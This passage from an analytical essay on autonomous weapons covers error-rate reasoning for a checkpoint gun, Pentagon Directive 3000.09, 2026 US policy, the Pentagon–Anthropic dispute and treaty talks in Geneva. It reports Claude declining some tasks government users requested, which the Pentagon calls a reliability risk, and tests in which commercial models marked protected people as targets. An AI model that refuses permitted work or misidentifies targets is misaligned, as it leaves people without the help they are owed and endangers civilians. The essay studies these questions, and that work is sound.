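That requires her to know what the gun will fire at, how often it makes mistakes, who uses the road and how long the gun will run, but not to predict each target. Suppose that in tests it mistakes one innocent car in 10,000 for an attacker. If 400 cars a day use the road and the gun runs all day for a month, she should expect it to fire on about 1.2 innocent cars. If it runs only during a night curfew, when five cars a day pass, the expected number falls to 0.015 a month, or about one car in five and a half years.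 The gun is equally accurate in both cases, but she controls the hours, and she would find it hard to claim that she could not have foreseen a death in the first case.

She cannot determine from the calculation whether using the gun is lawful. The law sets no acceptable number of mistaken attacks, and her estimate is reliable only if the tests resemble conditions on the road. She would also have to consider how likely a real bomber is and whether a barrier would stop him.

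Such estimates are least reliable when the targets are people or ordinary objects that an enemy has put to military use. The ICRC (2026) argues that recognising such objects depends on "nuanced, context-dependent cues" that general target descriptions capture poorly, and that a person's protection can change rapidly just before a strike. A soldier who was a lawful target when an officer launched a drone may be surrendering when it arrives. The officer cannot know this in advance, so unless the drone can reliably recognise surrender, she should probably not send it against people who might give up.

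The duty to call off a mistaken attack is also hard to meet if nobody is watching the weapon. The law requires only feasible precautions, so a submarine commander whose weapon is out of contact may not have to supervise it. At a checkpoint with a bunker and a working camera, supervision is plainly feasible, and leaving the gun unsupervised to free a soldier for other work seems hard to defend.

*Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction is mainly a rule about how people use weapons, not which weapons they have, and rejects the stronger claim that unpredictability makes autonomous weapons indiscriminate by nature. The argument is persuasive for a weapon used in an empty stretch of sea. But if a weapon is so unpredictable that its user cannot limit its effects anywhere civilians might be, there may be few places to use it lawfully.

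### Directive 3000.09

The 2012 and 2023 versions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons both require engineers to design weapons so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate" levels of human judgement. Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 version for leaving this and other ambiguities in place. There is a reasonable case for some flexibility. A captain defending her ship against a stream of missiles may have to exercise her judgement when she switches the guns on, whereas an officer attacking a house has time to consider that particular target. A single rule for both would be either impossible to follow on the ship or much too lax for the house. But this flexibility also means that an official who wants a weapon can decide that very little judgement is appropriate.

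The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it even sets out how to get permission for weapons that attack without such approval. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, which is more than the directive requires.

Instead, the Department relies heavily on review and testing. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon, three senior officials have to verify that:

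- its design allows for appropriate human judgement;
- it will keep to the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask for further input;
- its design and planned use take account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets;
- there are plans to test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

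Before the military fields the weapon, senior officials check the test results, the operators' training and a full legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the software quickly if it goes wrong, and that there is a system for detecting changed conditions. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings later differ substantially from those the officials approved. This partly answers Andreas Matthias's worry that a machine's continued learning will make its old tests useless, although someone still has to decide which differences are substantial.

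These checks are demanding on paper, but the exemption for supervised defence against equipment would probably cover the Patriot. A new Patriot would then still need tests and a legal review but not the senior officials' approval, even though the Patriot's record is the best evidence of how supervised weapons go wrong.

The Department also sets no maximum error rate. It wants unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels", which it says "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Accepting some risk is sensible, since a weapon that never fires is useless. But the philosophers Simpson and Müller proposed that robots must make civilians safer than human troops would, and the directive contains no such comparison. A weapon could therefore pass the review and still put civilians in more danger than soldiers would.

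An official told reporters that the 2023 revision was "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website. A comparison with the Department of Defense's 2012 version mostly supports that description, though some of the changes matter.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the weapon must keep to | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| What testing has to achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
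| Military officer on the review | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Vice Chairman |
| Supervised defence that needs no senior review | Protecting bases and craft with people in them | Also protecting deployed craft with nobody aboard |
| What that defence may target | Anything except people | Equipment |
| If an armed drone with a human-selected target loses its radio link | It must not select a new target | No separate rule, but a weapon with an autonomous mode generally needs senior review |
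| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception, but a separate duty to carry out legal reviews remains |

The limit on area is an improvement, because an officer can estimate the danger to civilians much better for one valley than for a province. The row on lost radio links is relevant to drones like those in Ukraine, which keep following a marked truck after jamming cuts the link. Both versions allow this. A drone designed to pick a different truck would be an autonomous weapon, and the senior officials would normally have to approve it.

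The waiver could be a large loophole. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can excuse a weapon from the senior review in urgent cases, and urgent need is common in war. An Army official attributed the unreliable turret on SWORDS to haste.

The policy is also narrow, applying only to the Department of Defense and excluding mines and cyber operations. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has been active in US drone operations abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy for police or border forces. The directive does not specify whom to punish after a wrongful attack or who should compensate the victims. It is mainly meant to prevent bad weapons from reaching the field, and military discipline, criminal law and the state's own duties have to deal with what happens afterwards.

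### Changes to US policy in 2026

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that one of the memorandum's four aims is to keep AI systems reliable and controllable. Another is "accountability", which she summarizes as preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, without mentioning wrongful killing.

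The targeting doctrine that the military had revised in April gives a clearer indication of where policy may go. It suggests that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

Changing the definition of an autonomous weapon could have more effect than changing the phrase about human judgement, because the definition determines which weapons senior officials review. If the Pentagon narrowed it to weapons that use advanced AI, for example, a simple heat sensor connected to a gun could go unreviewed. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for an update instead of a complete rewrite, because people cannot agree on what the term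 means.

In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to use autonomous weapons, and on 2 December an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for working out the details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command might make it easier to identify who is responsible for a weapon, or it might just add another office that can shift blame to others.

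### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national security supply chain risk in March 2026, and Anthropic sued.

The government's main argument was about reliability and command. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing some tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. The Pentagon therefore worried that a defence system might fail when soldiers needed it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said troops would rest easier if private companies could not "insert their opinions in the chain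 of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also claimed that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, an accusation the company denied (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

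The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She struck down a designation Hegseth had made under a different law, and blocked both a government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing business with it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review the decision.

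The appeals court had to decide whether the Pentagon could treat Claude as a supply chain risk, not whether Claude would make a good targeting system. The Vals tests, in which Claude and other commercial models marked protected people as targets, give some support to the claim that current models are unreliable, but they do not show whether the supplier or the government should decide when a model is good enough. The government can argue that its reviewers exist to make that decision and answer to elected leaders. A supplier can reply that the government can waive or rewrite the review.

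In principle, the directive's tests should catch the reliability problems that both sides worry about. A weapon that unexpectedly does not fire on an attacker would not be working as intended, and neither would one that fires on a school. If a manufacturer clearly warns that its product is unfit for a task and the military uses it for that task anyway, most of the responsibility for the result passes to the people who chose to use it.

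### The campaign for a treaty

International pressure for new rules began among academics. Noel Sharkey, Robert Sparrow, Peter Asaro and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not meet legal standards.

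The legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied that the report confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with lawful weapons that people use unlawfully. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder someone with it. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, added that if autonomous weapons really could not meet the legal standards that Human Rights Watch cited, they would already be unlawful without a treaty. ("IHL" stands for international humanitarian law.)

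Schmitt was right about the confusion, but a treaty could still be useful. General rules leave each army to decide whether its weapon and plan are lawful, and outsiders usually find out only after people have died. A treaty can settle the matter beforehand. The ICRC points to anti-personnel mines, for which states first agreed on restrictions and precautions. Most states eventually banned the mines, although a careful soldier could in theory have used them without harming civilians.

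States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted 11 guiding principles. They reaffirmed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) notes. They also agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and that states should consider this responsibility throughout a weapon's life.

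The principles are not legally binding, but the convention works by consensus, so the United States and Russia accepted them along with countries that want a ban. Under the accountability principle, a state cannot treat a robot as the culprit. But the principle does not identify which person should answer instead or guarantee that anyone deserves blame, so it does not close the responsibility gap that worried Sparrow.

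### The review conference of November 2026

By late 2026, diplomats had made enough progress for a treaty to seem possible. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of an instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. At the convention's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating binding rules.

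Their proposal failed, and the conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take. The instrument may become a binding protocol, but nobody has committed to that. The conference was also supposed to review how well states were following the existing convention, but procedural disagreements prevented it.

More than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty at the conference, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by Anews. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. States that resist new rules argue that the existing law of war is adequate, but they also have an interest in keeping their options open. An Associated Press report published by WFTV describes Russia and the United States as wanting "a freer hand" to develop autonomous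 weapons, and notes that campaigners put most of the blame for obstruction on Russia. Self-interest does not make these states' argument wrong, but the Kargu-2 case in Libya suggests that investigators often cannot find out how an autonomous weapon chose its target, which makes the argument less convincing.

Supporters of a treaty want rules that would stop machines from killing without human control or accountability, and they think time is short. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". The UN human rights office added that armed groups and criminals may find it increasingly easy to obtain weapons that target people, which should give powerful armies a reason to support a treaty too.

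The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. It is concerned that users cannot predict an autonomous weapon's actions as well as a bullet's path, and it believes people should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, as Anews explains.

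Officials and campaigners disagreed about how much the conference had achieved. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but admitted that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The experts have a definite task and a date, which makes it harder for opponents to argue that the subject needs more study, but any one of the convention's 128 members can block agreement again in 2028.

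Supporters could avoid that veto by moving the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, an option that Stop Killer Robots had raised before the conference. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines similarly negotiated their treaty outside the convention in the 1990s, but neither Russia nor the United States joined that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those two countries would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons, though it might make allies reluctant to buy them or to fight beside forces that use them.

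### How much control responsibility requires

Governments that oppose a treaty accepted the 2019 principle on human responsibility and have not argued in Geneva that a robot should be held responsible. US policy also places the duties on people. Opponents and supporters of a treaty disagree about what a person must be able to know and do before it is acceptable to leave an attack to a machine.

The United States and the Red Cross disagree more about the checkpoint gun than about a rocket-defence battery. The United States already uses weapons like a battery that fires only at incoming rockets, behaves predictably and has an operator who can stop it. The Red Cross would restrict such weapons but not necessarily ban them. Under the US directive as it stood in 2023, senior officials could approve the gun, which selects and shoots people, if they were satisfied with the tests, the legal review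 and the commander's opportunity for judgement. The Red Cross would ban the gun because it targets people, even if an officer had studied every test result and accepted responsibility in writing for each death.

Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon asks for "appropriate human judgement". The phrases sound similar enough that diplomats could probably agree on wording that combined them. But to make a difference at a checkpoint, the wording would have to specify whether a human decision at six in the morning is enough control over a shooting at noon.
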